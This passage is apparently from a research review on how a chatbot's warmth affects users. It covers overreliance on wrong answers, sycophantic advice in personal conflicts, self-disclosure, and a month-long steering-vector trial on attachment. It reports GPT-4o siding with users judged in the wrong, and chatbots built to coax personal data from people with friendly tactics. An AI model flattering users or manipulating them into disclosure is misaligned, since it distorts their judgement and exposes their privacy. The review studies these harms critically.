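When the chatbot was wrong, a warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it). Someone who would accept 40% of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 58% of a warm one's. But this estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure for the warm chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from 42%, which hardly matters, to 72%, which would be alarming.

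The table gives the odds with the warm chatbot divided by the odds with the neutral one, so a value of 1 means tone made no difference. The intervals are based on the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm to neutral | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 | .030 |
| Agreeing with a right answer | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 | .057 |
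| Agreeing with any answer | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 | .077 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 | .347 |
| Answering correctly overall | 1.20 | 0.89 to 1.61 | .225 |
| Sending the chatbot a message | 0.49 | 0.09 to 2.52 | .388 |
| Visiting another AI source | 1.27 | 0.28 to 5.75 | .751 |
| Visiting an ordinary website | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.11 | .502 |

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first row because it is the only statistically significant one, but the estimate for right answers is almost identical and only just misses significance. The simplest interpretation is that warmth made people a little more inclined to accept the chatbot's answers, right or wrong. That is overreliance when the chatbot is wrong, but it helps when the chatbot is right, which may be why overall accuracy didn't fall. The researchers had predicted more agreement in general, but the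 test closest to that prediction, in the third row, wasn't significant.

They call warmth's influence "indirect" because it didn't measurably change whether people checked or how many questions they got right, and because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust it. Four of the seven held it against the chatbot. The researchers think warmth worked as an unnoticed tie-breaker, nudging participants towards the chatbot's version when, for example, they had read in one place that the answer was elephants and in another that it was dolphins.

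This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. If warmth mainly sways people when sources conflict, it should matter more when the chatbot is wrong, because other sources are then most likely to contradict the chatbot. Instead, the effects were nearly equal for right and wrong answers, though the questions were so confusing that participants may have found conflicting sources in both cases.

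The statistical adjustments are also a problem. The researchers controlled for how much participants trusted chatbots in general, but measured this after the task. If chatting with a warm assistant had raised that trust, the adjustment would have removed part of the effect they were looking for. The adjustment for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot has the same problem, because participants gave those ratings after seeing its answer.

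### What made people check

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 didn't do so for any. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit other sources but more likely to send the chatbot a follow-up message, so some of them were asking the chatbot to verify its own claims. People were more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

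Participants showed no detectable difference in how much they checked the chatbot's wrong and correct answers, apparently because they couldn't tell which ones needed checking. A correct answer from the chatbot multiplied their odds of answering correctly by about eight, even though they could use the whole web. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which websites disagree. People who consulted other AI tools did better overall, but no better on the questions where they consulted them more than usual, so their higher accuracy may have more to do with the kind of person who uses these tools than with the tools themselves.

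The study can't show that tone has no effect on checking. The interval for visiting ordinary websites runs from a tenth to three times the odds, so warmth could have substantially discouraged checking without the researchers detecting it. The participants may also have been unusual, because most people who opened the survey left when they learned about the browser extension.

### Taking the user's side

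People usually have to judge an adviser's answer without a list of options or an agreed solution. Cheng and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. The first, discussed earlier, varied both style and agreement. The researchers took four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one, a man tells his family about his wife's pregnancy at Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four disputes, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster each time.

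GPT-4o's own replies served as the sycophantic versions, and GPT-4o then rewrote them to say that the poster was in the wrong. To vary the tone, it rewrote both kinds of reply in the voice of a close friend. The friendly critical reply in the pregnancy case starts with "Hey there", says plainly that the timing was insensitive, and ends with a promise of support and a heart.

In the second experiment, the researchers used only the neutral-sounding replies and told some participants that a person had written them. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when given the same conversations.

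The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends | Wish to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) |
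| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

"Making amends" combines three questions, about apologising, doing something to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. People also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, though nobody received the messages.

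The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own conflicts. In the live chat, sycophancy made people about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Yet they rated the sycophantic AI's replies as better and trusted it more. People may have been less willing to make amends because the sycophantic AI invited them to consider the other person's view in fewer than 10% of its messages.

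The experiments with people compared an AI that approves with one that disapproves. They had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical AI making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. For the live chats, the researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts, where an AI that always disapproves could be as unfair as one that always approves.

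### How much of the blame falls on tone?

In the October 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, tone had little or no effect on people's judgements about the conflict. Making a critical reply warm and human-like changed people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.15 points, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.47. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the effect of taking the person's side. The sample was large enough to rule out a large effect of tone on the average participant.

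The live chats can't add to this comparison because the researchers told both versions of the AI to be polite, respectful and empathetic. They do show that an AI's agreement still distorts people's judgement when the tone is the same. They also show that an AI can tell people with empathy that they are in the wrong, and leave them more willing to apologise than an AI that takes their side.

Tone did seem to affect how people felt about the AI. Surprisingly, sycophancy appeared to help less when the wording was warm. It raised people's wish to use the AI again by 0.83 points with neutral wording, but the estimates imply a rise of only 0.26 with warm wording. Moral trust, the belief that the AI is honest and well-meaning, followed a similar pattern. Warmth raised trust in a critical reply by 0.41 points but, if anything, lowered trust in a sycophantic one. These differences are only just statistically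 significant. In the journal version, only the difference in moral trust remains significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the figure printed for it, −0.57, is the preprint's figure for the wish to return.

This fits Sun and Ting Wang's finding that when a chatbot shifts to agree with people's opinions, they trust it less if it is complimentary but more if it is neutral. Participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot and rated how authentic it seemed. Among the complimentary chatbots, the one that shifted to agree seemed less authentic than the one that kept presenting both sides (3.55 against 4.03 out of 7). Among the neutral ones, the one that shifted seemed more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). Participants who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. People may see sudden agreement as a sales technique when it comes with praise, but as an independent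 opinion when the chatbot sounds professional.

Compliments in that experiment also made the chatbot feel more like a real conversation partner, which was associated with more trust, so the net effect of a friendly manner depended on what came with it. However, participants rated the two chatbots similarly for qualities such as warmth and praise, giving the complimentary one 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. The experiment also measured trust on a topic with no single right answer, so it can't show whether anyone accepted a falsehood.

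If these two studies are right, making an assistant less warm without making it less sycophantic could backfire, because its flattery would become harder to recognise. The second experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives some indirect support for this, since participants who thought their adviser was more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't protect them from its influence.

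People don't always trust a model more when it agrees with them, though. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a language model, and some used one that agreed with them even when they were factually wrong. That group relied on the model only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end, while trust in the ordinary model rose. People may notice a model's factual errors more easily than they notice that it is judging their own behaviour too generously.

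### A friendlier adviser with worse advice

In the studies so far, the researchers fixed what the chatbot would say and changed its manner, but in a real assistant the two can change together. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, gave an AI adviser different personalities and let it advise people freely. Their 64 participants played investors with set preferences, such as steady dividends and low risk. The AI asked about those preferences and then discussed several companies, one at a time. Participants rated each company as an investment, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with a financial expert's.

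Some participants compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. They preferred the extroverted adviser and felt more satisfaction and emotional trust with it, even though it gave worse advice. Participants in general seemed unable to judge the quality of the advice, which is a serious problem in finance, where a bad choice may not become obvious for years.

The study doesn't show that friendliness alone caused either result. The instructions made the extroverted adviser agreeable and open, but also low in conscientiousness and neuroticism, and gave the other adviser the opposite traits. An adviser told to be careless might well give worse advice, however friendly it is. The participants were also choosing investments for an imaginary person, so they had less reason to scrutinise the advice than people investing their own savings.

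Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xiao, Yazan and Situmeang (2024), in which a competent conversational style made customers more willing to accept a chatbot, but a warm one didn't. Warmth did make the chatbot seem less risky. This doesn't contradict the later experiment, because being willing to use a chatbot is different from believing a particular answer, but it suggests that sounding capable may matter more than sounding kind. Yazan and colleagues also cite Cao, Li and Jiang (2024), who found that people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it was more human-like. Forgiveness could keep people using a chatbot after they have caught it in a mistake. An experiment with six questions and no feedback on the answers can't measure that effect.

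### When errors and acceptance rise together

If a warm style makes a model less accurate and also makes people more likely to believe it, the two effects multiply. The number of wrong answers people accept is the number of questions, times the share the model gets wrong, times the share of those wrong answers that people accept.

Suppose a neutral assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and people accept 40% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right ones. Suppose a warm version gets 170 wrong, an increase close to the average that Ibrahim and colleagues found in fine-tuned models, and people accept 60% of its wrong answers and 80% of its right ones. These acceptance rates are invented, but the changes in odds are roughly the size that Yazan estimated in an experiment.

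| What warmth changes | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral assistant) | 100 | 40 | 630 |
| Only how readily people accept answers | 100 | 60 | 720 |
| Only the model's accuracy | 170 | 68 | 581 |
| Both | 170 | 102 | 664 |

The model makes 1.7 times as many errors and people are 1.5 times as likely to accept each one, so the number of accepted errors is 2.55 times as high. Separately, the two changes would add 28 and 20 accepted errors, or 48 in total. Together they add 62, because people also accept the model's extra errors more readily.

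The loss of accuracy also changes whether warmth does more good than harm. If warmth affected only acceptance, people would accept 90 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones, which would be a net benefit unless a wrong answer did more than 4.5 times as much harm as a right one did good. When the loss of accuracy is included, people accept 34 more right answers and 62 more wrong ones, so warmth does net harm even if a wrong answer does only a little more than half as much harm as a right one does good.

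The calculation assumes that people are as likely to accept the extra errors as the old ones, which may be wrong. Many of the extra errors could come from the model agreeing with something false that the user already believes, like the woman who thinks that coughing stops a heart attack. She would need little warmth from the chatbot to accept that answer. If people accepted 95% of the 70 extra errors because they already believed them, the total would be about 127 accepted errors instead of 102. But if the extra errors were mostly obvious ones, such as doubts about the Moon landings, people would reject more of them and the total would be below 102.

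## Experiments on disclosure: do people tell a warm chatbot more?

A warm chatbot might also change what people say to it. The grieving woman in the earlier example mentioned her father's death, her low mood and living alone, though her remark about coughing didn't require any of it. Most experiments on self-disclosure have varied something other than warmth, such as whether people believed they were talking to a machine or whether the chatbot talked about itself. The few that come close to testing a friendly manner suggest that it makes people more comfortable and perhaps more truthful, but they don't clearly show that it makes people reveal more.

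### Why people might open up to a machine

One explanation is that people don't expect a machine to judge them. In 2014, as Hatmaker reports in *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California invited 239 adults to a laboratory for an interview modelled on a clinic's intake appointment. An animated character on a screen asked the questions. According to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, participants who believed only a computer was involved answered more openly, and were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves, than those who believed a person was operating the character. In an interview quoted in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Psychology Today Features Study Suggesting People Disclose More to Virtual Humans* (2014), Lucas explained that these participants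 felt nobody was observing their answers at the time.

Another explanation is reciprocity. When one person confides something, the other often feels obliged to confide something similarly personal. In Stanford CIS's *Why you should think twice before spilling your guts to a chatbot*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo gives the example of a chatbot that mentions it was created last year and then asks when the user was born. People who would leave their age blank on a form might well answer.

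People may also open up because the chatbot seems to care. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies a model from relationship research in which closeness grows when someone discloses something and the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. On this view, the first reply to a disclosure strongly affects whether the person discloses anything else.

The three explanations predict different results if a developer changes one thing about a chatbot and leaves the rest alone:

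| Explanation | The tone becomes neutral | The chatbot stops talking about itself | Users learn that a person is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of judgment | Little change, unless the replies now seem disapproving | Little change | People disclose less |
| Reciprocity | Little change | People disclose less | Little change |
| Perceived care | People disclose less | Little change | People may disclose more, since a person can care |

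Lucas's experiment tested only the last column. *It's Only a Computer*, a companion paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, says that virtual interviewers may encourage disclosure when they are designed to be supportive and "safe" to talk to. People might have told a cold interviewer less, even if they were sure nobody was watching.

### Does it matter who people think is listening?

In a 2018 experiment, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested the effect of believing that a chat partner is a chatbot. All participants chatted online with a person, but the researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that their partner was a chatbot. Participants discussed either their feelings about a problem or their schedule for the day, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. *Replika in the Metaverse* gives the sample size as 98.

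In Ho's experiment, people disclosed as much to the supposed chatbot as to the supposed human. Those who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than those who went through their schedule, and the benefit was the same whichever partner they thought they had. This conflicts with Lucas's result, perhaps because a medical interview gives people more reason to fear judgment than a chat does. Ho's participants also got human-quality replies, which the chatbots of 2018 could not have written. The result may not hold for every conversation, since Ho (2018), a Stanford doctoral dissertation, concludes that disclosure and later wellbeing can depend on whether people think their partner is a chatbot.

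*Digital Confessions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 286 people talked to either a human or a chatbot that showed either little or much empathy. People rated their disclosures as equally intimate with both. They feared judgment less with the chatbot but trusted the human more, and these two effects might have cancelled out. Perceived anonymity was the only variable that directly affected intimacy.

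This study is one of the most direct tests of expressed empathy, and it gives little support to the idea that empathetic replies make people disclose more. But it could easily have missed a small effect. If half the participants got each level of empathy, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. It also relied on people's own ratings of how intimate they had been.

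People don't always disclose more to a chatbot that is labelled as a machine. A researcher quoted by PsyPost found that people opened up somewhat more to a chatbot that had a human name and was introduced as human, even when they suspected it was a bot. A wish for someone who cares could explain this result, but fear of judgment can't.

### A chatbot that confides first

*I Hear You, I Feel You* (Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test of reciprocity, and Lee (2021) gives a full account in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*. For three weeks, 47 students in Japan talked to a chatbot on Facebook Messenger for about seven to ten minutes a day. The chatbot asked everyone about their mood and their day, and every other day it asked two sensitive questions, for instance about abuse or how they would prefer to die. It acknowledged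 their answers with plain phrases such as "I understand".

The groups differed in the small talk between these two parts of the conversation. One group had none. In the second group's small talk, the chatbot said a little about itself, and in the third's, it shared deeper thoughts and feelings, based on a human counsellor's background. The students knew where this material came from.

Students whose chatbot confided the most wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions, followed by those whose chatbot confided a little. Both groups revealed more about their feelings than the group without small talk, but not significantly more facts. The gap was small in the first week and widened after about day 9, so a single-conversation experiment would probably have missed it. Ratings of intimacy rose from 4.93 to 5.87 out of 7 among students whose chatbot confided the most, but only from 4.43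 to 4.75 among those who had no small talk.

In interviews, one student said the chatbot's openness made answering seriously a "responsibility", as reciprocity predicts. Students in all three groups also said they were less embarrassed because the chatbot wasn't human. One knew that researchers might read the answers but felt safe because only the chatbot was there, much as Lucas would expect. The absence of a human listener may explain why students answered such questions at all, and reciprocity may explain why some wrote more. Their answers also stayed as deep in a later phase, after the chatbot had shared some of the answers with a mental health professional.

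The evidence for reciprocity is weaker than it first appears, though. Students without small talk complained that the chatbot felt like a daily survey, so they may have written less because they were bored. Comparing the two small-talk groups avoids this problem, and students in those groups wrote longer answers to the more confiding chatbot but didn't disclose significantly more feelings. The analysis also doesn't appear to account for each student answering up to 20 sensitive questions, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. In Kirk's month-long trial, relationship-seeking models raised people's comfort with sharing personal information by only 2.47 percentage points.

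A chatbot can also reveal too much about itself. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 students one scripted session with an AI counsellor that revealed nothing, a little or a lot about its own experiences. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it revealed a little, and less close if it expressed deep emotions. When it looked human, their ratings generally rose as it revealed more. The study measured how students felt about the counsellor, not what they told it, but it suggests that the invented bereavement in the relationship-seeking reply could put some users off, particularly in a plain text window.

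Disclosure also doesn't always grow with time. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) had 26 students do daily exercises with either a chatbot or a small robot, both running on the same language model. Between the first and last day, the share of messages that revealed intimate opinions or emotions fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot and rose from 27% to 42% with the robot. Only 12 students used the chatbot, but the decline fits Lee's finding that students wrote less about their feelings in the daily mood questions over the weeks.

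### Friendly questions and direct questions

All these researchers wanted to help people by getting them to open up. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, instead studied chatbots that try to collect personal data for someone else's benefit. They randomly assigned 502 people to an ordinary chatbot or one of three kinds that sought personal details, then counted the details each person gave. Participants learned the real purpose afterwards and could withdraw their data.

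| Chatbot | How it behaved | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted without trying to collect data | Fewest | Low |
| Friendly and reciprocal | Helped, showed empathy, shared stories about other people, then asked | More than the ordinary chatbot | Lower than with the two below |
| Useful first | Helped, then asked | Most, level with direct | High |
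| Direct | Simply asked | Most, level with useful first | High |

The friendly strategy didn't obtain the most data, but Zhan and colleagues call it the clear winner. Its advantage was that people trusted the friendly chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and none reported discomfort. People expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot, and one participant compared its questions to an interrogation.

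People were also more honest with the friendly chatbot than with the useful-first and direct ones. The researchers checked some participants' answers against the recruitment platform's records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Seventeen of them had used the useful-first chatbot, 16 the direct one, 4 the friendly one and 3 the ordinary one. The study included false details in its count, so the useful-first and direct chatbots probably had a smaller lead in accurate details than in total details.

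The best way to judge the effect of friendliness is to compare the friendly chatbot with the useful-first one, because both helped before asking and asked about equally often. In this comparison, friendliness reduced the number of details people gave. The ordinary chatbot's low count is little evidence about tone, because it seldom asked for anything. The friendly chatbot's questions tended to follow from the user's own concern, while the others jumped to names, ages and contact details. The counting method may also have favoured the blunter chatbots. Software searched the conversations for 103 types of information, such as age, job and health conditions, so a long account of a bereavement could count for less than a list of basic facts.

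The friendly chatbot was also instructed to reassure people about confidentiality. That reassurance could have made them feel less at risk even without any empathy, and a neutral chatbot could make the same promise.

Asking for information in conversation rather than on a form made a larger difference than the chatbot's tone. More than 90% of people who used one of the data-seeking chatbots revealed something, compared with 24% of those who saw a form asking for similar details in exchange for a more personalised chat. Making the chatbot colder would leave most of that difference in place.

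### How users connect empathy with privacy

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic (*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, October 2026). Almost all said they shared more when they perceived empathy, including details of grief and trauma. Yet most didn't believe that a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them. They opened up because it seemed to understand their situation, responded without judging them and gave useful help. The perceived-care explanation may therefore require only that people feel understood, not that they believe the chatbot cares.

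Participants reacted differently to chatbots' lack of real feeling. One could tell ChatGPT more because they were unlikely to feel embarrassed with a computer program. Another wouldn't discuss her trauma with a chatbot that seemed robotic. A less warm assistant might therefore make the first person more open and the second less so, and an experiment that reported only the average could show no effect.

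Empathy could also make people suspicious. A few participants felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with their frustration, and one said it would make her less open.

Some participants raised privacy worries before the interviewers mentioned the subject, but most took no steps to protect themselves. A few avoided voice conversations because they found it too easy to get carried away. A few others assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would take better care of their data. That assumption is risky because a company can change a chatbot's tone without changing how it stores or uses conversations.

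These interviews can't show that empathy caused people to share more. Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy, and all of them had used chatbots for therapy or companionship. Someone who describes a bereavement will usually get a more sympathetic reply than someone who asks for a recipe, so empathy and disclosure would occur together even if the disclosure always came first.

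### When disclosure helps and when it exposes people

An assistant can't respond to a problem it doesn't know about. If the grieving woman mentions that her father died of a heart attack, the assistant can suggest that she tell her doctor about the family history. More open answers can also improve an assessment. In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo had a chatbot share worries of its own before asking students about theirs. A second chatbot asked the same questions without sharing any worries. Stress ratings from the first chatbot's conversations agreed more closely with a standard questionnaire (0.94 against 0.86), and its students made more practical plans for coping.

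Ho's experiment suggests that talking can be a relief in itself. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes a study in which people talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks. They disclosed more over time, their mood improved after the conversations, and they reported less loneliness, though their loneliness might have eased anyway.

The same details can harm people if the wrong people see them. One of Cao's participants pointed out that medical law requires healthcare professionals to keep information safe, but he didn't know who might see what he typed into a chatbot. Users may not know who built the chatbot either, since platforms let outsiders publish their own versions. Zhan and colleagues cite research showing that people have given ChatGPT medical records and payslips, and that models can leak personal details memorised from their training data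 and infer someone's income or location from text. People also reveal things about friends and relatives, who haven't agreed to it.

The effect of a disclosure also depends on how later replies use it. An assistant that knows the woman feels worst at night could suggest that she arrange to ring her sister then. A company that wanted her to use its product more could make the assistant message her then, when she would find a message hardest to ignore. Even well-meant replies can be unwelcome. One of Cao's participants, who had discussed his father's death with a chatbot, disliked getting sympathetic replies later in the same chat when he only wanted a quick answer.

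Finally, people can protect themselves only if they judge the risk correctly. Suppose telling an assistant about her low mood would do the woman 10 units of good. If she expects 12 units of harm, she will keep quiet, and if a warm reply lowers her estimate to 4, she will talk. The warmth has helped her if the true harm is 2 units, but hurt her if it is 15. Zhan's friendly chatbot produced the harmful kind of error, because it seemed less risky than the direct one but collected data for the same purpose. Cao's participants suggested ways to make the true risk smaller or easier to judge, including automatic deletion, passwords for sensitive conversations and independent checks that companies delete what they promise to.

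## Month-long randomised trials: attachment, dependence and wellbeing

People rarely become attached to something in ten minutes, so single-conversation experiments reveal little about emotional dependence. The grieving woman might enjoy a friendly assistant on the first evening, but by the tenth she might be bored with it or unable to settle without it. Several teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and followed them for three or four weeks. The trial that Kirk and colleagues published in December 2025 is the most informative because it varied friendliness in measured steps. Friendlier models made people somewhat more attached but didn't improve their mental health.

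### How a steering vector works

The researchers used a steering vector, which changes a model's internal activity directly, to make one model more or less friendly by small amounts. Asking for "slightly more warmth" in a system prompt is imprecise, and users can undo it by asking for something else.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers, and the last one gives a probability for each possible next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers of the same length. The researchers add it to the activations at one layer, after multiplying it by a number called λ (lambda), which sets the dose:

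new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Suppose the activations were just three numbers, (2, 5, −1), and the vector was (1, −2, 0.5). With λ = 0.5, the new activations would be (2.5, 4, −0.75). With λ = −1, they would be (1, 7, −1.5), which pushes the model in the opposite direction. With λ = 0, the activations would stay the same.

To find a vector that corresponds to relationship-seeking, Kirk and colleagues had three language models write thousands of test conversations, in which each user message had one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. A training program then adjusted the vector but left the model itself alone. For each pair of replies, it calculated how much adding the vector favoured the relationship-seeking one:

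gain = ln(P₁(seeking) ÷ P₀(seeking)) − ln(P₁(avoiding) ÷ P₀(avoiding))

P₀ is the probability of a reply without the vector, and P₁ is the probability with it. If the vector doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding reply, the gain is 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.39. The program searched for a vector that produces a large gain when added and a strongly negative one when subtracted.

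The trial applied the steering vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, at five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), ranging from cold and formal to most sociable. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated how sociable, sensitive, warm, personal, human-like and friend-like the model seemed. Their ratings rose in a straight line with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent. Steering was also more stable than prompting. When simulated users told a model halfway through to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had their manner set by a prompt.

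As a side effect, the model's sycophancy score rose steadily with the dose of the vector, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so people who got a friendlier model in the trial probably got a more agreeable one too. Most scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2% to 5% of the original model's at the doses used in the trial.

### Four weeks of daily conversations

The main trial began with 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomised the dose, the topic, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. About 400 people received each dose. Half the participants talked about their health, careers, relationships and other personal matters, while the other half debated British policy with a model that argued in favour of a proposal. Both groups chatted for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks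 and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. Of those who started the conversations, 91% finished the month.

The main comparison is between the two positive doses, which made the model relationship-seeking, and the two negative doses, which made it relationship-avoiding. The p-values in the table are corrected for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding (pp) | 95% confidence interval or p |
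|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.48 | 11.67 to 17.28 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 | p < .001 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | p < .001 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Liking it | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | p = .042 |
| Better mood straight after a conversation | +2.53 | 1.37 to 3.69 |
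| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.47 | p = .040 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |

The largest effects were on how people saw the model. Effects on reliance and self-disclosure were much smaller and only just statistically significant. People felt considerably better understood by the relationship-seeking models but didn't find them more helpful.

The topic mattered more than the model's manner for several of these outcomes. Compared with debating policy, talking about personal matters raised reliance by 8.61 points, comfort with self-disclosure by 6.66 and the wish for future AI companionship by 7.50. The gap in comfort with self-disclosure more than doubled over the month, from 4.15 points to 9.26. Making an assistant less warm would therefore leave much of the reliance in place as long as people kept talking to it about their troubles. Part of the gap in reliance comes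 from the choice of comparison, though, because people who debate policy with a chatbot get little advice to act on.

Memory made little difference, even though participants could tell whether their model had it. They rated the model's ability to remember them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it. Participants whose model had memory rated it as slightly more friend-like (by 2.98 points), but most other effects were close to zero.

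A month with a relationship-seeking model also made participants more inclined to think that AI systems in general are really conscious and have feelings (by 4.93 points), though most still thought otherwise. This could matter for dependence, because someone who believes an assistant can miss them may find it harder to stop talking to it.

None of these figures isolates the effect of warmth, because the vector increases all the friendly traits together, and the tests showed that it increases sycophancy too. The comparison is also between a friendly model and an actively distant one. If talking to a cold model makes people less attached than talking to an ordinary one, part of the 6-point difference in separation distress is due to the cold model. The researchers left the unsteered model out of the main comparison because users could change its manner just by asking.

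### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure people get from something, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave the tenth cigarette of the day and hardly enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with AI. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting by separation distress.

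After the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding models had risen, each by just under 0.2 points per session. An experiment that stopped after one session would have greatly overestimated the appeal of friendliness.

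Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all the models, with an extra 0.61 points a week for each one-unit increase in the friendliness dose, such as from −0.5 to 0.5. Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week overall, and slightly faster with friendlier models.

The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking faded. Wanting rose more for friendlier models, but that difference only just reached significance (p = .045). The overall rise came mostly from the final week, when participants were about to lose access. By then, feeling sad that the week's conversations were finished could have meant being sad that a month-long project was over, rather than being dependent on the AI.

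To test behaviour as well, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Of the participants, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported far more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). But the rate did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% of those who said goodbye to the other models. Perhaps they had hoped for some acknowledgement and got a formal reply.

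### What a number needed to harm of 23 means

Averages can hide people who react differently, so the researchers also estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% ("aligned engagement") | 13.8% ("satiation") |
| Liking fell | 23.0% ("dependency") | 18.1% ("aligned disengagement") |

Relationship-seeking models raised the odds of the dependency pattern by 28%. Kirk and colleagues report a number needed to harm of 23, meaning one extra case for every 23 users, or a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that roughly 21% of people with relationship-avoiding models showed the pattern, compared with 25% of people with relationship-seeking ones. When the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model and people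 who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one, the number needed to harm was 11. That is a difference of about 9 points, from roughly 18% in the policy group to 27% in the personal group.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, which is defined only by the direction of the two trends. Someone who liked the model slightly less each week and was slightly sadder at the end of each week would qualify, even if neither change affected her life. The test was also one-sided (p = .025), so it could detect only an increase.

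The difference could also appear even if friendliness had no effect on wanting. Separation distress rose with every model, but people came to like the relationship-avoiding models more and the relationship-seeking models less. If two participants become equally sad to finish each week, the one who has grown to like her cold model counts as healthily engaged, while the one who has tired of her charming model counts as dependent. Some of the 4.3 points may therefore reflect people getting bored with a charming manner, which isn't usually a harm.

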